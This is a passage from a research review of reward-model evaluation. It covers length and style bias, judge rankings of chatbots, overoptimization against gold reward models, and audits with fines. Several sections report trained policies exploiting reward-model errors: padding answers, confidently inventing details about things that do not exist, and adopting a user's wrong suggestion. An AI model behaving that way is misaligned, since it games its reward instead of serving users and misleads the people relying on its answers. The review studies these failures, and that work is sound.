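The other test concerned length. The team used DistilBERT, a small model that rates how positive a text is, as the reward model, on the reasonable assumption that length barely affects its ratings. They resampled about 9,000 reviews so that the share of long reviews rose from 50 to 100 percent among positive reviews and fell from 50 percent to zero among negative ones. The naive estimate changed sharply with the mix. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero, and the single-rewrite estimate was also small but drifted downward.

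These results are good evidence that the double rewrite removes the influence of typos and lopsided samples. However, the true effect was zero in both experiments, so a method that always returned roughly zero would also have passed. A third experiment partly addresses this by estimating the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores, an effect that should be positive. The estimate stayed almost constant as the team varied how complex the helpful answers in the sample were, but nobody knows the effect's true size. A stronger test would have used a reward model with a known bonus for each word and checked whether the method recovered it.

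### Results on real reward models

The team then estimated the effect of length on scores from FsfairX, ArmoRM and OffsetBias, using the movie reviews and ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions with plain-language answers. In standard deviations of the score, the naive estimates were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates across the reward models. The naive estimates were also much larger for complexity and helpfulness, but smaller for positive sentiment.

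The choice of method also affects how well a correction appears to work. NCSOFT built OffsetBias to fix several biases in FsfairX, including length bias. When measured with the double rewrite, the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and OffsetBias may have begun to penalize complex writing.

The paper prints ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen ELI5 answers, four short and four long. Their averages show how the estimates can come apart:

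| Original answers | Original | After one rewrite | After two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four short | 0.109 | 0.138 (long) | 0.134 (short) |
| Four long | 0.123 | 0.114 (short) | 0.114 (long) |

The naive difference is 0.014. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives an average effect of 0.019, with the longer version scoring higher in all eight cases. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0.002, with the longer version scoring higher in five. Eight answers are far too few to estimate the effect well, but they show how a consistent advantage for longer answers can almost disappear when GPT-4o writes both versions.

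Reber and colleagues conclude that correlations in the data substantially bias naive estimates. If so, some of the length bias reported in the literature may be an artifact of how researchers measured it. This explanation is convincing for studies that pool answers to different prompts. It's less clear for the correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 in *A Long Way to Go*, which were measured within prompts and so already exclude differences between them, although better content could still explain part of these correlations. The reward models in that paper were also older and weaker, and *RATE* did not test them.

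Two later papers used the same kind of double rewrite on other reward models and found a clearer preference for longer answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, to test four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a popular collection of preference data. The models preferred the longer version 60.1 percent of the time, though the average difference in score could still be small, because this figure counts only how often the longer version won. The researchers also collected three human votes on each pair. On average across length and four other features, such as jargon and vagueness, the presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

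Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, lengthened human-preferred answers and then shortened them again. On helpfulness questions, an ordinary reward model built on the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 favoured one of the two versions about 75 percent of the time. This was presumably the longer version, since the test was meant to reveal a preference for length. A reward model they trained to attend more to the prompt split almost evenly, 52 to 48. A small length effect in a few leading reward models therefore doesn't mean that other reward models will have a small one.

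### What else changes when an answer gets longer

It is hard to make an answer longer without adding content. One sample answer from Bharadwaj and colleagues says in a single sentence that exercise helps the heart and muscles and reduces stress. The longer version also mentions jogging, cycling and the stress hormone cortisol, and recommends 30 minutes a day. Some people would find it more useful, so a reward model may score it higher because of the added information, not the word count.

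When a rewriter lengthens an answer without adding facts, it tends to make the writing worse. One ELI5 answer includes the question "When was the last time you compared an Orc IRL to WoW?" GPT-4o lengthened this to a question about the last occasion on which the reader "drew a comparison" between the two. ArmoRM gave the long version 0.12 and the re-shortened version 0.16. A reward model could raise scores for length and lower them for clumsy phrasing, so that lengthening has almost no net effect. This violates the second assumption, because lengthening makes the phrasing clumsy and shortening does not.

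Rewriting an answer twice can also change its content. In the table above, the short answers gained 0.025 points after GPT-4o lengthened and then re-shortened them, while the long answers lost about 0.009 after it shortened and then re-lengthened them. Reber and colleagues would attribute this to style, and some of the short originals were sloppy. But GPT-4o may also have added facts to the short answers and kept them in the second rewrite, and cut details from the long answers that it couldn't restore.

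In an extreme case from the paper's experiment on helpfulness, the original answer listed five hit songs. GPT-4o made it less helpful by reducing it to a sentence announcing some songs, then tried to make that version more helpful by adding a friendly opening, without restoring the songs. Comparing the two rewrites therefore measured the value of a friendly opening. Length rewrites are usually milder, but shortening a detailed answer can discard information in the same way.

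Rewritten answers are easier to check in mathematics, because a program can test whether a padded solution, like those in *One Bias After Another*, is still correct. For ordinary questions, the best available check is to read a sample of the rewrites. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that judging the quality of rewrites is subjective, though they found it fairly easy in practice.

### From padding to a trained policy

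Even a perfect measurement of padding might not predict how a reward model would score a policy that writes longer answers, because policies don't necessarily pad. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues of policies trained on rubrics. Criteria that asked for something to be present carried 90.2 percent of the rubric weight. Longer answers to the same prompt tended to satisfy more of these criteria, but not more of the criteria that asked for something to be absent. This suggests that policies can earn reward by adding items, which is different from restating the same items in more words. The double rewrite deliberately excludes the value of added items, so the length effect can't show whether they are useful to the reader.

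A small average effect can also hide effects that a policy could exploit. If padding raised the score by half a point on half of all prompts and lowered it by half a point on the rest, the average treatment effect would be zero, but a policy that learned to pad only where it helps would still gain a quarter of a point on average. In the eight ELI5 answers, always choosing the longer rewrite scores 0.002 points higher than always choosing the shorter one, and choosing whichever scores higher increases that margin to 0.0045. With so few answers, some of that margin is noise, but reinforcement learning makes the same kind of selection over many thousands of answers.

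The policy can also add different kinds of text from what GPT-4o adds when asked for a longer answer. Lu and colleagues tested one alternative by writing long versions that drifted slightly off topic. On helpfulness questions, their ordinary reward model preferred the on-topic long version only 50 percent of the time, so it did not consistently penalize drifting. If a policy trained on that reward model found an irrelevant addition that raised the score, the reward model might do little to penalize the irrelevance.

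For these reasons, a small length effect is not very reassuring when either run has trained on the judge or on a closely related reward model. It is more reassuring when neither has, because the extra length is then less likely to be text that this particular judge overrates. Reber and colleagues present their method as a way to understand a reward model in isolation, and say it is unclear how the effects they measure will carry over to a language model trained on that reward.

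### What the PIKA data can show

The length figures in *PIKA* seem to suggest that length has little effect on the score, but the paper's analysis did not test this by rewriting answers. PIKA is a dataset of difficult synthetic prompts with answers by GPT-4o. The researchers scored the answers with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, then a leading public reward model. Besides the pooled correlation of 0.31 and the 30.8 percent of prompts on which the longest of five answers won, the paper reports that the chosen answers averaged 5,343 characters, 7.5 percent more than the 4,969 for the rejected ones.

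A correlation of 0.31 means that length predicts only about 10 percent of the variation in scores. The advantage of longer answers within prompts is still too large to be luck, because with 5,000 prompts, chance would move the longest answer's share of wins by only about half a percentage point. If lengths and scores are roughly normally distributed within each prompt, the longest answer's 30.8 percent share of wins corresponds to a within-prompt correlation of just under 0.3, almost the same as the pooled correlation.

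The 7.5 percent gap in length between chosen and rejected answers is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may be small only because the answers varied little in length. The five answers came from one model with mild randomness, so their lengths were probably similar. Under the same assumption, a gap of this size would arise if answers to one prompt typically varied in length by about 11 percent.

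None of these numbers shows that length caused the higher scores. One PIKA prompt asks for the causes of eye twitching, relaxation techniques, dietary changes, medical treatments and the rare cases that need surgery, and a longer answer may score higher because it covers more of that list. Lengthening and re-shortening the answers would help separate the two explanations. If the advantage disappeared, coverage or some other difference in content would be the likelier cause. If it remained, Skywork would probably be rewarding length or the wording that comes with it. Either result would apply only to answers whose lengths differ by around a tenth, whereas a training run can easily double the length of a policy's answers.

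## How well reward models rank whole models

A reward model that is bad at picking the better of two answers can still rank two language models correctly if its mistakes fall evenly on both, because a ranking averages over hundreds of answers. If its mistakes favour one model, it can rank them wrongly even when it is good at picking answers.

### Mistakes that average out and mistakes that don't

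Suppose model A's answer is better than model B's by 0.2 points on every prompt, and two reward models score both models' answers to 500 prompts. The noisy reward model adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 to each score. The biased reward model's random errors have a standard deviation of only 0.1, but it also gives 0.3 extra points for a habit that only model B has, such as writing long introductions.

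| | Noisy judge | Biased judge |
|---|---|---|
| Random error in each score | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Bonus for model B's habit | 0 | 0.3 |
| Chance of picking the better of two answers that lack the habit and differ by 0.2 points | 56% | 92% |
| Measured lead of A over B on 500 prompts | 0.2 ± 0.06 | −0.1 ± 0.006 |
| Chance of ranking A first | 99.9% | almost zero |

The noisy judge is barely better than chance on a single pair, but over 500 prompts its errors mostly cancel, and it almost always ranks A first. The biased judge would score far higher on a benchmark of answer pairs in which B's habit is rare, yet it ranks B first, and more prompts would only make the wrong result look more certain. Length can work like this bonus. If the model from one training run writes longer answers on nearly every prompt, any points for length itself raise that model's average relative to the other's.

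A judge that treats every model alike can still rank them in the wrong order. According to *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), this consistency is enough to recover the true ranking when the judge sorts answers into two levels, such as right and wrong, but not when there are three or more. For example, a judge might give a 3 to every answer that deserves a 2 and score all other answers correctly. If 40 percent of model A's answers deserve a 1 and 60 percent deserve a 3, A's true average is 2.2, and the judge gives it 2.2. If all of model B's answers deserve a 2, the judge gives B an average of 3.0 and wrongly ranks it above A. Reward models score on a continuous scale, so they can make this kind of mistake too.

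### Ranking 63 chatbots

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, tested how well automatic judges rank real systems. They had 48 judges score every answer that 63 chatbots gave to the 500 prompts in Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Eight judges were reward models, and the other 40 came from prompting ten language models in four ways: to give a number from 0 to 100, choose a label from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", say yes or no to whether the answer was good (scored by the probability of yes), or compare the answer with one from an older GPT-4.

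The researchers turned each judge's scores into a ranking of the chatbots, for example by averaging them. Every chatbot answered the same prompts, so the arbitrary offsets between prompts cancel out. They compared each ranking with a human ranking of 59 of the chatbots, based on about 300,000 Chatbot Arena votes. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.8 means 90 percent of pairs are in the same order.

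The table shows results for rankings by average score, with GPT-4o's comparisons for reference. The last two columns, explained below, describe the judge's behaviour.

| Judge | Kendall's tau | Decisiveness | Bias toward particular systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.823 | 1.84 | 0.085 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.800 | 1.84 | 0.092 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 0.786 | 2.46 | 0.100 |
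| OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.757 | 1.39 | 0.076 |
| InternLM2-7B-reward | 0.731 | 2.35 | 0.113 |
| InternLM2-20B-reward | 0.728 | 1.90 | 0.098 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 0.716 | 2.30 | 0.114 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 0.641 | 2.49 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4o, comparing answers | 0.822 | 3.07 | 0.085 |

The best reward model, with eight billion parameters, did as well as GPT-4o and almost as well as the best judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 0.827. Reward models also need no prompt, which is an advantage because the choice of prompt mattered nearly as much as the choice of model for the language models. With the same method of building the ranking, Mistral Large scored 0.81 when it chose labels and 0.37 when its probability of saying yes was used as the score.

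A tau of 0.82 still leaves about 150 of the 1,711 pairs of chatbots in the wrong order. It probably also overstates how well reward models can rank training runs. The 63 chatbots range from weak to strong, and pairs that are far apart in quality are easy to order, whereas two runs from the same starting policy are often close.

The human ranking is also imperfect. Its votes came from different prompts than those in Arena Hard, though Gera and colleagues assume the two sets were similar enough. Voters may also favour long answers, which would raise the tau of any reward model that does the same. JuStRank did not adjust for length, whereas Huang and colleagues did when they used reward models to rank chatbots on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

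### Measuring bias toward particular systems

To find out which chatbots a judge overrates, Gera and colleagues compared win rates. For each pair of chatbots, they calculated how often the judge scored one above the other and how often people preferred it. The basic measure is:

bias toward a system = average over its opponents of (win rate according to the judge − win rate according to people)

Many judges produce more extreme win rates than people do. Where people preferred one chatbot about 80 percent of the time, Llama-3.1-405B tended to prefer it more than 90 percent of the time. This tendency alone would make a judge look biased toward every strong system and against every weak one.

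The researchers therefore fitted a curve that predicts each judge's win rates from the human ones, using a single parameter they call decisiveness. When decisiveness is 1, the judge matches people on average, and when it is 2, a human win rate of 80 percent becomes about 90 percent. They measured a judge's bias on each system as the distance from this curve, and summarized the judge by the standard deviation of its biases across all the systems. URM's value of 0.085 means that its win rates for a typical chatbot were off by about 8.5 percentage points after allowing for decisiveness.

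Among the 48 judges, those with more bias ranked the chatbots less accurately (bias had a correlation of −0.56 with tau), and more decisive judges ranked them more accurately (0.55). Low bias isn't sufficient, though, since OffsetBias had the lowest bias of the eight reward models but was only fourth best at ranking the chatbots.

Most of the judges overrated a chatbot called Athene-70B, often ranking it first, and underrated GPT-4-0613, which was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38 among the judges. Length or formatting could be responsible for these shared biases, but Gera and colleagues leave the connection between the biases and style to future work.

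Adding more judges won't remove a bias that they share. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a preregistered study of five recent LLM judges and nine systems, found values of tau from 0.167 to 0.889. The best judges put two of the 36 pairs of systems in the wrong order, and the worst put 15. A majority vote of all five put four in the wrong order, more than the best single judges did. Larger judges weren't reliably better either, since the low-cost Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed with people more closely than two larger Anthropic models did. However, nine systems are too few to tell whether the disagreements were systematic or random.

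### Accuracy, training and ranking

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark such as *RewardBench* (2024), where each prompt comes with a chosen answer and a rejected one. The most accurate reward model won't necessarily train the best policy. Whether it will rank finished policies best is a separate question, and benchmark accuracy doesn't guarantee that either.

JuStRank found that judges with higher RewardBench scores were not always better at ranking chatbots. The example of the biased judge would lead us to expect this, though Gera and colleagues also mention that some developers may have tuned their reward models to RewardBench.

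Most of the research is about training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after training. In a more controlled study, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They then treated each of the ten in turn as the true measure of quality and the other nine as imperfect substitutes.

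For each substitute, they measured its accuracy on RewardBench prompts and then optimized a policy against it, using either best-of-N (sampling N answers and keeping the one with the highest score) or PPO. The outcome was the share of the possible improvement that the policy achieved:

(true score after optimizing the substitute − true score at the start) / (true score after optimizing the true measure − true score at the start)

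The rank correlation between accuracy and this outcome was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy was informative, but substitutes with similar accuracy often produced policies of quite different quality.

Wen and colleagues also worked out what should happen if a substitute's score were just the true score plus independent random noise, with both normally distributed. In that case accuracy would determine how much of the reward gained in optimization is real:

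real share = (variance of true score) / (variance of true score + variance of noise)

When the noise varies as much as the true score, the substitute picks the better of two answers 75 percent of the time, and half of the gain in its score is a gain in the true score. Some actual results didn't fit this relation. Optimizing harder against the substitutes barely lowered the true score when one reward model was the true measure, but lowered it for nearly all the substitutes when another was. Random noise doesn't explain this difference, so some of the errors were probably systematic.

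All ten reward models came from the same language model and the same data, so the experiment would have counted any shared preference for long answers as quality.

### What RewardBench 2 adds

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, with 1,865 prompts in areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing would score about 25 percent on them. The team then tested whether benchmark scores predict how well reward models perform in use.

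To test best-of-N, the researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, on seven standard tests and had 113 reward models choose among the answers. A reward model's benchmark score correlated strongly (0.87) with the average result of its choices. To test training, they ran PPO with 17 reward models on the same language model, which had averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training.

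| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, with preference data that matched the PPO prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three built on Tulu, with deliberately flipped labels | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, with only Skywork preference data | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
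| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

(The best-of-16 and PPO results come from different sets of tests, so only figures in the same column are comparable.)

The three reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 answers. But training with them improved little on the starting policy, and the gap remained when the team tried a lower KL penalty. This is surprising because Tulu 3 and Llama Instruct both started from Llama 3.1 8B. Within the first group, the benchmark score hardly mattered, and the best policy of all came from a reward model that scored only 55.6.

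Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy it trains, but this advice doesn't apply to judging. In their PPO experiment, the Llama-based reward models worked poorly for training a Tulu policy, which does not show that they would rank finished Tulu policies badly. A judge from the same lineage as the policy might even be worse, because it is more likely to share the errors of the reward model used in training.

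A reward model can be excellent at best-of-N and still make the biased judge's mistake when ranking whole models, because all 16 answers in best-of-N come from one policy. If that policy always writes long introductions, a bonus for them raises all 16 scores equally and doesn't change the choice. When the other answers come from a policy without this habit, the same bonus can decide the comparison.

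### Reward models and the style of model families

Malik and colleagues found one such bias when they had reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Each family of reward models ranked answers from its own base model, or a close relative, slightly higher than the other families did. Better answers can't explain the difference, because all the reward models ranked the same answers. The difference persisted among reward models trained on the same preference data.

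LLM judges are less consistent about this. In JuStRank, Llama-3-70B gave its own answers win rates 9 to 15 points too high with three of the four prompts, but GPT-4o-mini rated its own answers too low with two of them.

*One Bias After Another* measures style in a way that doesn't depend on who wrote the answer. It asks how probable an answer is under one language model compared with others:

relative likelihood under model m = (log-probability per byte under m) − (median of the same quantity under the other models)

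A high value means that the answer reads more like something m would write. The researchers calculated this value for 4,800 answers and ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then correlated it with the scores of five reward models. The average absolute correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model. For single language models, it reached 0.2 to 0.4, with either sign. Squaring these correlations shows that the value accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in score ranks on average, and 4 to 16 percent for single language models.

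The paper treats these correlations as evidence that style contaminates the reward, which goes a little too far. Answers that are more probable under a good language model may just be better. The correlations also pool answers to different prompts, so they can reflect differences in baseline score between prompts. Still, together with the ranking experiment by Malik and colleagues, they make it likely that some of the effect is a real response to style.

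This matters most when the runs being compared started from different base models. Two runs from the same starting policy begin with the same style, so much of any style bonus cancels, but a run based on Qwen and a run based on Llama differ in style before training begins. Suppose their answers differ by one standard deviation in relative likelihood, and that the whole correlation is due to style. A correlation of 0.1 would then move the win rate between two equally good runs from 50 to about 53 percent, and 0.3 would move it to about 58 percent, which would look like a clear win on 500 prompts.

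A partial remedy is to score both starting policies as well and compare how much each run improved. This removes any style bonus that a run had before training. But training can also change style, and *One Bias After Another* warns that a reward model may push a policy toward phrasing familiar to the reward model. If the judge is related to that reward model, some of the measured improvement will come from this change in style.

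## Scoring a trained model with a second reward model

Because of overoptimization, part of the score that a policy gains in training comes from its reward model's mistakes. Researchers can estimate how much by scoring the trained policy with a second reward model not used in training. This works only if the second model makes different mistakes from the first, but reward models often make the same mistakes.

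### Gold scores and training scores

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the standard design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human comparisons were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a six-billion-parameter reward model instead. They called it the *gold* reward model and treated its score as the true quality of an answer. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and optimized policies against the smaller models with PPO or best-of-N. The *training score* is the score from the reward model that a run optimizes against, and the *gold score* is the score from the gold reward model.

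The team plotted both scores against the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point:

KL(new, old) = average over the new policy's answers of log( new probability / old probability )

KL is 0 if the policy hasn't changed, and 1 if the new policy's answers are typically 2.7 times as probable as they were under the old policy. For best-of-N, the team calculated KL as log N − (N − 1)/N, so choosing from 10 answers gives a KL of 1.4 and choosing from 1,000 gives 5.9.

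They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. With d for the square root of KL, two curves then fitted the gold scores:

best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold score rises and b sets how fast the gains diminish. The team chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and the curve then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. In reinforcement learning, larger reward models had a smaller b and almost the same a, so they could withstand more optimization.

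Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25 for best-of-N, and the training score simply equals d.

| Answers to choose from | KL | d | Training score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | about 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | about 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | about 9 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |

Going from 150 answers to 22,000 raises the training score from 2 to 3 but lowers the gold score from 1 to 0.75.

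The paper also shows the answers selected for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a training score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a training score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. But scores on individual questions are noisy. The best of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's, so the gold reward model makes mistakes too.

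If a reward model's errors were just normally distributed noise, the gold score would keep rising with the training score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. In their example, a reward model trained on data where longer answers were always better may learn that longer is always better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. In other experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

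### Why a run's own reward can't rank it against other runs

In the table above, the policies with training scores of 1 and 3 have the same gold score. Ranking them by training score would put the policy that scored 3 far ahead, though it has only exploited its reward model more. Runs with different reward signals are even harder to compare by training score, because a verifier's pass rate and a reward model's score have no common unit.

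In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, and smaller judges trained on its verdicts supplied the reward. The researchers rated saved versions of each policy on an Elo scale, as in chess. By the gold judge's ratings, a policy trained with a four-billion-parameter judge that reasons before its verdict peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, while a policy trained with the off-the-shelf version of that judge finished at 542. Which run is better therefore depends on when training stops. The two training judges' own ratings can't be used to compare the runs, because the researchers fitted each judge's ratings on a separate scale.

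A second reward model gives the runs a common scale, but it can still repeat the first one's mistakes. When both reward models' errors are random noise that varies as much as true quality, only half of a gain in the training score is real, so a gain of 2 points contains 1 point of quality and 1 point of error. If c is the correlation between the two reward models' errors, the gain according to the second one is

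measured gain = 1 + c

If the two reward models' errors are uncorrelated, the second model correctly measures a gain of 1 point. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it measures a gain of 1.5 points, and at a correlation of 1 it measures 2 points, the same gain as the training score.

### Reward models with the same pretraining

*Helping or Herding?* tested how much reward models share their errors. The team at Google pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed and, with it, the sample of text each copy was trained on. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. The resulting reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. The table shows how other reward models scored the summary that one of the largest models, with three billion parameters, picked as the best of 64.

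| Reward model giving the score | One random summary | Best of 64 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that chose the summary | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Same pretraining, different fine-tuning | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| Different pretraining | 0.67 | 2.35 | 1.68 |

A judge with the same pretraining measured 89 percent of the gain, and a judge with different pretraining measured 76 percent. Even the lower figure may be too high, because all of these models learned from the same preference data. Since the main evaluator, a larger T5 model, was also trained on that data, the team added PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen it. PaLM 2's ratings showed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the answers worse.

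If reward models make different mistakes, combining several of them should also improve the training signal. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested such combinations, called ensembles, in a version of the gold design. Their five reward models shared the same pretraining and data and differed only in the seed for fine-tuning. The team tried three ways of combining the scores:

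- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus a penalty for disagreement

With a quarter of the training labels flipped, ensembles raised the final gold score under best-of-N sampling by up to about 75 percent over a single reward model. Averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization, but the other two ways of combining them showed none with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With PPO, those two also needed a small KL penalty to prevent it.

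*Helping or Herding?* reached a less optimistic conclusion about ensembles. For best-of-64 summaries, ensembles with different pretraining had a win rate of 90 percent, compared with 87 percent for ensembles that shared pretraining and 85 percent for single models. But after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, summaries were twice as long, although the preferred summaries in the human data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Lists appeared in about half of the answers to helpfulness questions, compared with about 8 percent in the preference data. All five members of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so averaging their scores or penalizing disagreement could not help.

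*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes mathematically how, as an ensemble of reward models grows, its members' independent errors cancel and training converges on the policy that is best for their average score, which includes any bias they share. How the scores are combined can still affect length. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), training on the mean minus a disagreement penalty pushed answers towards the maximum length, as ordinary PPO did, while training on the lowest score kept them shorter.

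Shared preferences could also affect the story-writing experiment, in which every model came from the Qwen3 family. The gold judge, which gave verdicts without reasoning, rated policies trained with other non-reasoning judges higher than those trained with reasoning judges in seven of eight settings, although the reasoning judges were more accurate on ordinary test pairs. When Raychev and colleagues had a larger Qwen model compare 80 pairs of stories from two of these settings, it agreed with the gold judge on only 42. That is too few comparisons to show that the gold judge was wrong, but a high gold rating didn't guarantee varied writing, since one highly rated policy began 94 percent of its stories with the same line.

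### Kinship between the policy and its reward model

A policy can be related to the reward model that scores it, just as two reward models can be related to each other. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a relationship between policy and reward model makes the reward model easier to exploit. The paper takes its terms from economics, where a firm earns "rent" when it collects money without producing matching value.

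The study used small models from three families, Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, both as policies and as reward models. All the reward models were trained on preference pairs from the same pool. Each family contributed equally to the pool so that no reward model would see more of its own family's answers than of another's. The Qwen reward model learned faster, so the study trained it on fewer pairs to match its accuracy to that of the others. The reinforcement learning experiments covered all four pairings of Qwen and Llama policies with Qwen and Llama reward models, with three runs of each.

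The gold score was the average from two larger Skywork reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. The team put all scores on a common scale, in standard deviations of the scores on the starting policies' answers, and defined

rent = training score − gold score

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold score / gain in training score)

If training raises the training score by 2 and the gold score by 1.2, the capture index is 0.4, meaning that 40 percent of the gain in the training score does not appear in the gold score. The index is 0 if the gold score rises as much as the training score, and above 1 if the gold score falls.

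| Policy and reward model | Capture index | Average length in tokens | Share of added rent linked to length | Invents details about things that don't exist | Leaves factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy, Qwen reward model | 0.41 | 224 to 420 | 22% | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen policy, Llama reward model | 0.43 | 218 to 847 | 30% | 17% | 67% |
| Llama policy, Qwen reward model | 0.61 | 224 to 308 | 14% | 100% | 10% |
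| Llama policy, Llama reward model | 0.66 | 218 to 553 | 22% | 30% | 98% |

With an imperfect reward model, some of the gain in training score will inevitably not appear in the gold score. The two scores had a correlation of about 0.71, so if the relation were linear, selecting for high training scores would give a capture index of about 0.29. Best-of-N gave similar values, from 0.24 to 0.37. Reinforcement learning gave much higher values because the policies moved much further from their starting points and learned to produce what their reward models overrated.

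The gold score mostly levelled off and did not fall much. In the first run, the capture index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600, with almost no real gain near the end. Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues had left out of most of their runs.

Kinship made little difference to the capture index, which averaged 0.535 for the two same-family combinations and 0.52 for the two mixed ones. In a comparison at equal KL, the estimated effect of kinship was 0.002, with a 95 percent interval from −0.100 to 0.101, so a large effect is unlikely but a modest one is possible. The amount of training data mattered much more. For best-of-64, raising the number of preference pairs from 5,000 to 80,000 lowered the average capture index from 0.42 to 0.17.

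Reward models overrated answers from models in their own family by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations, and most of this bias was present before any optimization. Like the style bonuses that Malik and colleagues found, the bias matters mainly when comparing runs that started from different base models.

These results don't contradict *Helping or Herding?*, which tested reward models that were related to each other. A policy that is related to its reward model gets a roughly fixed bonus, whereas a judge that is related to the training reward model can miss the errors that training exploits. This second problem could also affect the gold score here, because the gold reward models came from the Qwen and Llama families and also labelled the training data. The true capture indices may therefore be higher.

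The last two columns of the table come from tests after training, in which the team asked the policies about 300 things that do not exist, such as studies, laws and novels, and also asked 300 ordinary factual questions. Although the Qwen and Llama reward models were equally accurate on test pairs, policies trained with the Qwen model confidently invented details, while those trained with the Llama model mostly explained how to look the answer up.

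When a user suggested a wrong answer, both small reward models also gave about the same score to responses that adopted it as to those that did not, whereas the gold score was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower for responses that adopted it. Using one of these models to judge a policy trained on the other would have missed this error.

To estimate how much length contributed to unbacked reward, or rent, the team compared the three runs of each combination on the same prompt at the same step. They measured how much rent rose with the logarithm of response length, then multiplied this by the growth in length over training. Length accounted for an estimated 14 to 30 percent of rent, though these estimates are correlational and overlap with the effect of formatting. Length was therefore an important source of rent, but not the main one.

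### Adding gold scores to training

The gold score can also enter training directly. In a further set of runs with the Qwen policy and Qwen reward model, Wang and colleagues "audited" a random share p of the answers. An audited answer received its gold score in place of its training score, minus a fine if its rent was unusually high:

reward = gold score − F × max(0, rent − threshold)

The threshold was the 90th percentile of rent among the starting policy's answers. In the main comparison, p × F was always 1, so rarer audits carried larger fines. The gold score was now part of the reward and was no longer a neutral judge, so the team used two Gemma 4 models to compare each trained policy's answers with the starting policy's.

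| Training condition | Answers audited | Fine F | Win rate | Capture index | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | none | 66.6% | 0.41 | 424 |
| Rare audits | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 | 479 |
| Occasional audits | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 | 416 |
| Frequent audits | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 | 504 |
| Audits without a fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 0.37 | 423 |
| Audits where two reward models disagree | 8% | 20 | 73.1% | 0.05 | 470 |
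| Gold score only | 100% | 0 | 75.7% | −0.26 | 525 |
| Lower of the Qwen and Llama scores | 0% | none | 61.4% | 0.22 | 728 |

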